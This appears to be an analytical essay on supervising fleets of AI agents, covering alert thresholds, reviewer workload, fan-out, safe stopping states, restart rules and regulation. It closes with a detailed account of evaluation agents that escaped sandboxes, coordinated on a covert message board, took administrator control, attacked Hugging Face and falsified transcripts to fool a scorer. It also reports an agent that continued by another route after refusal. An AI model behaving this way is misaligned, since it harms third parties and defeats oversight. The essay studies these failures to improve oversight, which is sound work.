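Agents can jointly break a limit even when each stays within its own. If each of the company's 100 agents may spend $10 a night, together they can spend $1,000, twice the nightly budget. Two drones flying towards each other at 10 metres per second each need 20 metres to stop, so they must start braking when they are 40 metres apart. A drone that allowed only the 20 metres it needs to stop before a wall would brake too late. If each drone had to wait for its operator before braking, they would need 200 metres.

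A limit that several agents share needs its own counter. Suppose no more than ten payment servers may be offline at once and nine already are. If two agents check the count at the same moment, both will see room for one more, each will take a server down, and eleven will be offline. To prevent this, each agent has to reserve its place before it acts, and the counter must handle one reservation at a time. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes such a sequence for agents in financial markets, in which the system reserves, confirms the hold, authorises, executes or blocks, and then reconciles its records with what happened. The last step matters if an agent crashes partway, because the company shouldn't release that agent's place until someone or something has confirmed that the server is back online.

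Another option is to divide the limit in advance. If the payment servers form five clusters and no more than two may be offline in each, the total can never exceed ten, and the clusters don't need to share a counter. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) formalizes this idea, with a contract for each component and a proof that the contracts together imply the system-wide limit. The drawback is that a cluster with two servers offline has to wait before taking down another, even if the other four clusters have none offline.

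An agent whose request is refused because a shared counter is full has usually done nothing wrong, so the refusal shouldn't count towards its attempted violations. The monitor should call an engineer if the counter stays full for longer than usual, or if more servers are offline than agents have reserved, which means something is acting outside the system.

### What Singapore's framework sends to a person

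In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework for AI agents in finance together with banks and technology companies. The framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the checkpoint verifies the agent's identity, compares the proposed action with the institution's rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, execute automatically, or observe, which lets the action go ahead but flags it for monitoring. A tamper-evident log records each decision.

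SAFR doesn't legally require institutions to send any action to a person for review. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS did not commit to making it mandatory. Each institution writes its own rules and so decides where escalation begins.

The framework does suggest what those rules should consider. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists five factors: whether the action is reversible, how much money is at stake, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is new or unusual. Weighing these factors, a bank would probably let an agent refund $40 to a regular customer but escalate a $50,000 transfer to an account it had never paid. Boksic writes for a company that sells monitoring software, but The Business Times'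 opinion piece gives a similar list: customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty.

Outsiders may find it hard to judge how well an institution has chosen its rules. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that a runtime control decides whether an action may proceed but doesn't show outsiders what the agents as a whole have permission to do. It proposes that institutions also publish a profile of those permissions and the evidence behind them.

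Under SAFR, the checkpoint escalates a doubtful payment to a person, but it can deny a clearly forbidden one and log it without alerting anyone. An agent could therefore request the same forbidden payment 50 times and leave only 50 log entries. An institution that adopts the framework should also escalate to a person after a set number of denials, and after the first denial for its most serious prohibitions.

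## How many alerts can the people on duty handle?

Each threshold also affects the workload of the people who answer the alerts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the invented company's monitor sends its two engineers about 109 alerts a day. Suppose each alert takes six minutes, with five for the review and one for switching from other work. The alerts then take up 10.9 of the engineers' combined 16 working hours. If the agents start on unfamiliar jobs and the false-alarm rate doubles to 2%, about 209 alerts arrive each day and need 20.9 hours. The engineers can answer only 160, so the backlog grows by about 49 alerts every day.

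The people on duty would reach 160 alerts at a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. A rise of half a percentage point would barely change the monitor's accuracy, but it would use up all their time.

### Why waits become long before the limit

Alerts don't arrive at even intervals, so some have to wait even when the engineers have time to spare. Suppose the engineers work one after the other and alerts arrive only during their shifts. If s is the average time an alert takes and u is the share of the shift that alerts take up, the average wait before a review starts is

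wait = s × u / (1 − u)

This standard result from queueing theory assumes that alerts arrive independently, reviews vary a lot in length, and one person takes the alerts in order.

| Alerts a day | Share of shift (u) | Average wait | Agents paused, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 68% | 13 minutes | 2 |
| 128 | 80% | 24 minutes | 4 |
| 144 | 90% | 54 minutes | 9 |
| 152 | 95% | 114 minutes | 19 |

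The last column applies if each alert pauses its agent until the review ends.

The wait rises steeply because a busy engineer has little spare time to clear a backlog. Suppose a cluster of alerts puts her an hour behind. If alerts normally take up 68% of her shift, she has about 19 spare minutes an hour and catches up in about three hours. At 95%, she has three spare minutes an hour and needs 20 hours to catch up.

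Pausing agents limits the backlog because a paused agent raises no alerts. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the backlog would stop growing once about 23 of the 100 agents were waiting, since the other 77 would raise only as many alerts as the engineers can answer. But those 23 agents would be doing no work. If agents kept working while their alerts waited, the engineers would take longer and longer to reach each new alert.

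When alerts share a cause, waits are longer than the formula gives. If a bad update makes 40 agents raise alerts at once, the last alert waits almost four hours. Waymo's remote assistants faced this kind of backlog during the San Francisco power cut. The company should therefore include time in the queue in the engineer's response time when it works out the latest useful moment for an alert.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

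Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from neglect time (a robot's neglect tolerance, expressed in minutes) and from the time a person needs to interact with it:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, each of the company's agents raises an alert about once every 881 minutes of the engineers' working time, including the 6 minutes it takes to handle the alert. Fan-out, the number of agents one engineer can supervise, is then 881/6, or about 147. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it falls to about 77, even if the agents work as well as before. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticises the original metric for ignoring false alarms.

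A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, usually without getting more done. A robot that works alone for hours may also need more attention overall if someone first has to write its instructions in formal logic. Olsen and Goodrich expect each interaction to take more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what every robot was doing. One of their ways to measure fan-out without the formula is to give a person more robots than she can handle and count how many are working acceptably at any time.

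The formula also assumes that the person responds as soon as a robot needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that vehicles spend waiting, either in a queue or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem (a loss of situation awareness):

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the company's engineer takes four minutes on average to notice an alert, her fan-out falls from 147 to about 88, so she can't handle 100 agents.

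Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. Each person used one of four displays, which ranged from a plain table to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. On average, interactions took 82 seconds, queues added 35 seconds, and unnoticed problems added 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

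Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The drop was 36% even for the system that acted by itself, which is the closest to on-call oversight. One of the more helpful displays, which highlighted periods when the operator would be busy and suggested changes to the schedule, did surprisingly badly because people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the experiment gives a good reason not to plan for the full 147 agents. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, and the company's engineers are busy 68% of the time on an ordinary day.

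A person can handle far fewer agents when she has to direct each one herself. Grosh and Goodrich (2020), in *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms*, cite evidence that performance drops once someone controls more than six or seven objects individually, and that people do better when they steer a swarm as a whole. The company's engineer can supervise 100 agents only because most of them need nothing from her at any given moment. In a serious incident, she may need a command that pauses or redirects a whole group.

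### What happens when most alerts are false

An engineer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 92% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 96% of the time at 2%. She could easily fall into this habit, especially with a queue of alerts waiting.

Operators in industrial plants have ignored frequent alarms. Explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two people and injured eight in 1998. According to the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), investigations found that the plant's operators routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident. The institute says that operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute in an emergency will quickly abandon the alarm list and look for the problem some other way. These accounts don't separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of the number of alarms, so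 the company can't use them to work out what precision it needs.

The best controlled evidence about approval requests comes from Anthropic's test of permission prompts, in which paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. Anthropic also reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

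*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that they trust it. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One person interviewed had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the boundary.

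Some prompts also give people too little information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. An alert at the company should therefore describe what the action would change as well as the command.

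The Decoder reported that experienced users interrupt agents often, but they can do this only if they are watching. In one of the real coding sessions documented in *SWE-chat* (2026), a user asked for a change to a README file, saw the agent start running installation commands instead, and stopped it. An engineer on call for 100 agents wouldn't have seen this without an alert from a monitor. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether developers who check an agent's code carefully also pay close attention to the actions it asks to take.

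### What the process industries recommend

Chemical plants and refineries have worked on alarm overload for decades. Their main references are ISA-18.2, a US standard, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their targets:

| Measure, for one operator | Target | Poor |
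|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | 80%, 15%, 5% | – |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Many plants have far exceeded recommended alarm rates. In the Energy Institute's figures, the recommended number is 144 alarms a day, but actual averages range from 900 to 2,000, depending on the industry.

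Hollifield explains in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* that the figure of one alarm in ten minutes comes from the work each alarm requires. The operator has to notice the alarm, find its cause, decide what to do, do it and check that it worked. Restarting a stopped pump is quick, so an operator can handle several such alarms in ten minutes. Finding out why a tank with three inlets and three outlets is too full takes much longer, and a few of those alarms may fill an hour.

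There is little evidence for the exact number. *White paper makes sense of alarm system performance KPIs*, a trade-press article, traces it to a 1998 survey in which one alarm every ten minutes was judged very likely to be acceptable. Standards later expressed this as about 150 a day, and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 dropped the daily figure. According to an article in *Chemical Engineering*, the suggested targets come largely from the practical experience of companies on the committees.

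Daily averages can also hide floods. Hollifield gives the example of a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, within the target, but included 118 alarms in one period of 40 minutes and 134 in another of 30 minutes. He counts every alarm beyond ten in ten minutes as probably missed, and estimates that the operators missed 182.

The company's 109 alerts in 16 hours average 1.1 every ten minutes, close to the industrial target, while 209 average 2.2, which counts as poor. But the match with the target depends on the assumed 6 minutes per alert. If an engineer had to read an agent's whole history and needed 20 minutes, one alert every ten minutes would be twice what she could handle. The IChemE Safety Centre says that other industries need to adjust the targets to their own situation. The company can more safely borrow the method of timing the reviews and tracking the busiest ten minutes as well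 as the average.

### Six ways to reduce the load

The table applies six remedies to the day with 209 alerts, nine of them real.

| Remedy | Alerts | Hours needed | Hours available | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 209 | 20.9 | 16 | 9 |
| Group related alerts | 109 | 10.9 | 16 | 9 |
| Rank by severity | 209 | 20.9 | 16 | 9 |
| Automated first review | 48 | 4.8 | 16 | 8.1 |
| Twice as many engineers | 209 | 20.9 | 32 | 9 |
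| 52 agents instead of 100 | 109 | 10.9 | 16 | 4.7 |
| Raise the threshold | 108 | 10.8 | 16 | 8.4 |

**Grouping.** The table assumes that 120 of the 200 false alarms arrive in sets of six with a common cause, and that the monitor combines each set into one alert. The trade-press article recommends the same for plants, where a single message would give a diagnosis and advice. Repeated alarms are also easy to reduce. Hollifield says that 10 to 30 badly configured alarms commonly produce 60–80% of the total. Many of them switch on and off rapidly because a measurement hovers around its threshold. A deadband stops this by requiring the measurement to move well back from the threshold before the alarm resets. For example, a disk alarm that goes off at 90% full might not reset until usage falls to 85%.

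Grouping alerts can hide a separate, simultaneous problem. If a network fault sets off alerts about 40 agents and a malicious web page has hijacked one of them, the alert about the hijacked agent may go unnoticed in the group. The company should group alerts by evidence of a shared cause, not just by time, and keep critical violations separate. Approving a whole plan instead of each step is also grouping, but the plan may not show a dangerous detail that appears only once the work starts.

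**Ranking** alerts determines which ones wait, but doesn't reduce the work. If 5% of the alerts are urgent and the engineer always takes those first, the urgent ones wait about six minutes on average even on the overloaded day, because they wait only for the review in progress and any other urgent alerts. About 49 of the lowest-ranked alerts go unanswered each day, and one of them could be for a dangerous action. Ranking also loses its value if people mark too many alerts as urgent. The Energy Institute recommends giving 5% of alarms high priority, but its figures put the share at 35% in practice.

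**Automated first review.** The table assumes that a second program dismisses 80% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones. The engineers then have far fewer alerts to review, and 17% of them are real instead of 4%. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so even if they had also reviewed every command, the total blocked would have been less than 90%. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better.

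If the program wrongly dismisses something, nobody sees it. Improving the program can also create new gaps. Anthropic strengthened its check after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with invented cases. On new attacks, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) found that screening by risk was the only approach claimed to offer both high security and little fatigue, and that no product had adopted it. Anthropic's check seems to fit that description, and in August it became the default for many users of Claude Code.

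With two engineers on duty instead of one, the average wait on the 209-alert day would be under five minutes. That is shorter than the 13 minutes for one engineer with 109 alerts, because either engineer can take the next alert when the other is busy. But 96% of the alerts would still be false, so both engineers could slip into dismissing them. Each might also assume that the other had taken an alert. A shared queue that assigns each alert to one engineer prevents this without sending every decision through a leader, whom Grosh and Goodrich identify as a bottleneck in hierarchies.

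**Cutting the number of agents** to 52 brings the alerts back to 109, provided that the remaining agents don't take on the others' work. Alerts depend on the number of actions, so 52 agents that carry out all 10,000 actions would raise as many alerts as before. With fewer actions, some work, such as installing security patches, is done late or not at all. Still, this is the quickest remedy when an unfamiliar job suddenly produces more alerts than the engineers can answer.

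Raising the threshold to bring the false-alarm rate back from 2% to 1% means catching 8.4 dangerous actions instead of 9, if the monitor's scores for safe and dangerous actions follow bell curves of equal width. The extra misses will be the least suspicious-looking of the actions it used to catch, and they may all be of one kind, such as deletions that resemble routine clean-up. Users make a cruder version of this change when they tell a coding agent to stop asking about a type of command, because that removes the alert however suspicious a particular command is.

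The company may still be better off with the higher threshold. If an engineer has no spare time, answering a weak alert means leaving another unanswered, so the nine real alerts in the first row of the table are useful only if she reaches them in time. If she takes alerts in order and the backlog grows for a week, a new alert waits about two working days behind more than 300 others.

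## What should happen after a trigger fires?

If an alert can wait two working days for an answer, the company has to decide in advance what its agents do in the meantime, because the person who would otherwise decide hasn't answered yet.

For each trigger, the company needs to decide whom the monitor alerts, who may stop the agents, what the agents do while they wait, how long the person has to respond, and what happens if nobody answers. The table gives possible choices for three triggers. All figures for the company are invented.

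| | Agent tries to delete a backup | Patching stalls at night | Two agents dispute a minor setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the call | Engineer on call, then her colleague | Engineer on call, then her colleague | Whoever is on duty next morning |
| Who may stop agents | Either engineer | Either engineer | Either engineer |
| Agents meanwhile | This agent stops, the others carry on | Stalled agents stop, the others keep patching | Both leave the setting alone |
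| Time to answer | 10 minutes each | 40 minutes in total | One working day |
| If nobody answers | Pause every agent with the same instructions | Put half-patched servers back on the old version | Keep the old setting |

The first trigger has a short deadline even though the monitor has already stopped the agent, because other agents may be following the same bad instruction.

Either engineer should be able to stop the agents without asking anyone. If she had to find a manager first, the manager's response time would be added to hers, and a late stop can mean losing a database. A needless stop usually only delays some work. But the company can reasonably require a second person to agree before she restarts the agents.

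A second person on call greatly reduces the number of unanswered alerts. If two engineers each independently miss 10% of night-time calls, both will miss 1%. With one severe alert a week, that is about one unanswered alert every two years. But a fault in the paging service would block both calls, so the monitor should reach the second engineer by another route, such as an ordinary phone call.

For the remaining cases, the company can choose the default by comparing expected losses. Suppose 8% of a trigger's alerts are real and pausing the agents until morning delays work worth 200 minutes. If a real case would waste 10,000 minutes, letting the agents continue loses 800 minutes on average, so they should pause. If it would waste 100 minutes, the average loss is only 8 minutes, so they should continue. An engineer's silence isn't evidence that the alert was false, so the 8% stays the same however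 long the monitor waits.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A drone with rotors can hover while its operator decides what to do, but hovering uses power. If it has 12 minutes of battery left and needs 8 to fly home, it can hover for at most 4 minutes before it has to leave or land where it is. Hovering is therefore a safe state with a time limit, and the operator's deadline has to fall within that limit.

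A group may have no safe state even when each member has one. Suppose 20 such drones turn for home at once and must land one at a time on a single pad, taking 30 seconds each. The first arrives after 8 minutes, and only eight have landed by minute 12, when the other 12 run out of power in the air. The designer has to give them more places to land, or call them back earlier and in turns.

The same problem arises in software when an agent is partway through a change. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old table to a new one, and the alert arrives 30 minutes into a 40-minute job. If the agent stops immediately, some records will be in one table and some in the other, and the service may fail to find them. Finishing takes 10 more minutes, while undoing the work takes 30. Unless the alert is about the move itself, finishing is probably the safest choice.

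The company can avoid the dilemma by dividing the job. Many databases can treat a group of changes as a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. A single 40-minute transaction might block other work, but 20 two-minute transactions would not block it for long. If the service can find every customer after each transaction, the agent can stop safely within two minutes of an alert.

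That gives the company two kinds of stop. In an orderly stop, the agent continues to the next safe point. In an immediate stop, the monitor cuts off the agent's access, even if that leaves work unfinished. An agent that is deleting the wrong records needs an immediate stop, because every further deletion adds to the damage. So does an agent that someone may have hijacked, since nobody can trust it to clean up. A simple script can then finish or undo the interrupted work.

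### What happens when nobody answers

United Nations Regulation 157 sets detailed rules for how an automated car hands control back to its driver. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorway-type roads while the driver may attend to something else. When the system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a transition demand. It must intensify the request within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe fault, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

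When the system can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 167 metres in ten seconds and then needs 35 metres to stop at that braking rate, for a total of about 200 metres. At 130 km/h, the total is about 520 metres. The point at that distance before the event is the latest useful moment from the section on deadlines, except that this calculation allows for a driver who never responds.

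Drivers vary too much for any short deadline to suit all of them. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers in a simulator took to resume control when there was no emergency. The times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, and reading made drivers slower. Ten seconds is enough for many drivers but not all, so the car needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the driver. Drivers may also need more time after taking the wheel to understand the traffic around them.

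A car stopped in a motorway lane is not very safe, but it is safer than a moving car that nobody is driving. "Minimum risk" means only the least risky of the remaining options. The company's equivalent might be to leave some servers unpatched overnight, which is less risky than letting a faulty agent patch them.

Drones need a default response to a lost link, because even an attentive pilot can't send commands without one. The European Union's rules for small drones (Delegated Regulation 2019/945) require most classes to have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or, if that fails, to end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air and on the ground. The rules set no common time limit, and the right response depends on the aircraft and the place, since flying home suits an open field better than a street lined with cranes.

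Predictability matters because other people have to work around an aircraft that nobody can command. In the United States, an unmanned aircraft that has lost its control link can transmit transponder code 7400, so air traffic controllers know what has happened and can keep other aircraft clear of its planned route.

The company could give its agents a similar rule. An agent that loses contact with the monitor for two minutes would accept no new jobs, continue to its next safe point, release its locks and wait. Other agents and the engineers would then know what it was doing without having to ask. If the monitor crashed, all 100 agents would stop, which would delay maintenance but leave the servers running.

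### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to override the system's output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. A button that halts a database change midway would arguably not comply. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

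Article 14 sets no response time and does not specify what a system should do if nobody presses the stop button. A company could therefore install a working stop button and still have no plan for an alert that nobody responds to.

The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Agents that patch ordinary servers would probably not count as high-risk, though they might if they served as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.

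### What the engineer needs when she takes over

An engineer who has been asleep knows nothing about the last six hours. If she has ten minutes and an agent has taken 200 actions, reading the whole record would leave her three seconds per action and no time to decide. The alert should therefore give her:

- what fired the trigger, with the evidence
- what the agents have already changed, and what is half-finished
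- what the monitor has done so far, such as which agents it has paused
- what she can choose, and whether each choice can be undone
- how long she has, and what will happen if she does nothing.

For example, an operator might get an alert saying that agent 41 tried to delete Tuesday's backup and the storage system blocked it. The alert would add that the monitor has stopped agent 41, that four other agents with the same instructions are still running, and that the monitor will pause them too if she doesn't respond by 03:20. She can understand this in a minute and open the full record if something looks odd.

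The evidence should come from records that the agents can't edit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, though always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, but an engineer who relied on those transcripts would also have been misled. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but they give a good reason to keep a separate record of what each agent did.

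### When the agents may start again

Suppose the agents carry out 100 patch installations an hour, and the monitor pauses patching when more than 10% fail in an hour. If the true failure rate is exactly 10%, chance alone will put the hourly figure over the threshold in about 42% of hours. If the same threshold decided when patching restarts, the agents would keep stopping and starting even though the true failure rate had not changed.

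A stricter threshold for restarting prevents this. If the monitor allowed a restart only when the measured rate was 4% or below, a cluster with a true rate of 10% would qualify for a restart in about 2% of hours. Engineers call this gap between two thresholds hysteresis, and the deadband that keeps a disk alarm from repeatedly switching on and off is an example of it.

Paused agents install nothing, so an hour without failures doesn't show that the fault is fixed. The company needs a trial on a few servers, but enough of them to detect a remaining fault. With a true failure rate of 10%, ten installations would all succeed 35% of the time, but 30 would all succeed only 4% of the time. A repaired cluster with a normal failure rate of 1% would also fail a 30-server trial about a quarter of the time and have to repeat it. That delay seems acceptable when someone had good reason to stop the agents.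 After a successful trial, the company can restart five agents, then 25, then all of them, so that any remaining fault reaches few servers before the monitor detects it.

After a serious violation, agents should restart only once someone has found the cause, tested the fix against the original case, removed anything the agent left behind and signed the decision to restart. Counting successes is the wrong test here, because if an agent tried to delete a backup, 30 harmless actions afterwards show very little about whether it would try again. The restarted agents also have to check the state of the servers again, because the engineers may have changed them in the meantime.

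OpenAI has applied such conditions. After pausing its model for long tasks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, then restored only limited access. In August it tightened security for Astra, a more capable model that it had not yet released. It kept a significant number of workloads paused until each had moved to an environment that met the new standard, and it moved safety and alignment work first. Approving each workload separately is slower than restarting them all together, but it prevents one unsafe environment from delaying the others or being restarted with them.

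### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In the July 2026 incident, a system kept running through several warnings. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. OpenAI left out the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full capability.

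The first signals appeared during training runs. On 8 May, an agent that could not complete its task tried to reach the internet and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a message in a shared software service, asking whether other agents had a file it needed. Other agents found the message and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, according to OpenAI, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

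On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Activity that looks like an attack is normal in a test of hacking ability, which may have made the alert seem less serious.

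The evaluation continued for another week. Late on 4 July, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it became unavailable. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the routes it knew about. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

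Within about a day, agents were back on the internet. By the evening of 8 July, they also had a new message board. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined it within a few hours and exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which compromised parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues.

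No one at OpenAI stopped the attack. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, which nobody had yet connected with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation five hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37, and in that time agents gained control of more of OpenAI's internal infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

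Shutting the agents down took much longer than ordering the shutdown. By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked new launches of the evaluation. By 23 July, it had reported that all work with the models in question was shut down, but it found one more version running and shut that down on 29 July. Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Other agents can use what earlier agents leave behind, even after the earlier ones have stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July, a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential.

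### What went wrong with the response

Detection failed in places, but in May an internal team at OpenAI saw messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated, and responders saw them again in June. Such messages justify a call the first time they appear. Yet OpenAI reports that in early July the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response.

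The decision of 27 June also shows why it matters whether responders must justify stopping the agents or letting them continue. If they must justify stopping, they will usually let the agents continue when an alert has a plausible explanation. The same explanation may not be enough to justify continuing. Knowing that an evaluation caused the scanning, for example, did not establish whether anyone had authorised it.

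The conditions for the restart on 7 July were too narrow. OpenAI had closed the routes that the agents were known to have used, but the agents still had tasks they could not complete and the same tendency to look for ways around them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A restart condition aimed at the cause would have required OpenAI to remove those tasks or show that the agents would now give up on them. However, OpenAI learned much of this only afterwards, by reviewing millions of runs.

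Stopping individual agents would probably have achieved little. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, but hundreds of others already had the information they needed. When agents share a channel, the trigger has to apply to every agent that can read it.

Most of this timeline relies on OpenAI's own account. The outside researchers had access to more than a thousand transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, and they reached their findings about the agents' behaviour largely on their own. But they did not examine how OpenAI handled the alerts or check the claims in its report. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

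### OpenAI's new paging rules

In August, OpenAI described a new procedure for alerts from the monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the responders cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

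Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August this applied to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident, use tools. For Astra, it applied to any use with tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

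The last of these rules reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, responders let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, but the scanning was real. If the rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, a pause would have been due by 12:33 instead of beginning at 17:37. The rule's effect still depends heavily on what "false" means. If responders may dismiss an alert because the behaviour is normal for that kind of test, they could make the same decision as in June.

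The rule will also cause some needless pauses. Suppose the invented company adopted it for its critical alerts, of which two a day are false, and its engineers could clear 80% of the false ones within 30 minutes. The rest would cause a needless pause about once every two and a half days. That is easy to accept if each pause affects a few agents for an hour, but harder if it halts all 100, so the company would want to be able to stop one job or one group at a time. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task.

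The August rules did not yet have a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people OpenAI paged did not respond within a short time. OpenAI was still working on one, and until it was ready, the 30-minute limit depended on somebody being awake, reachable and willing to act.

OpenAI also planned to define which behaviours require escalation and how severe each one is. Its examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, so messages like the ones in May would have their own trigger. The plan sets out who may decide to pause work, isolate systems, notify other companies and approve a restart.

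### Would the new monitor have prevented the attack?

OpenAI claims that if its current monitor had been running, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The detection part of this claim is plausible, because the agents often said explicitly in their reasoning what they were doing, and a much simpler tool had already raised an alert in June.

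But OpenAI built the monitor and is making this claim about a past event. As in the replay tests of its trajectory monitor, OpenAI already knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Without that rate, readers can't tell how selective the monitor is, because one that paged someone about every evaluation would also have caught this one.

"More than a day" of warning may also be less reassuring than it sounds. The agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, over three days later. If the page had come only a little more than a day before the breach, the agents would have been out of their sandbox for almost two days by then.

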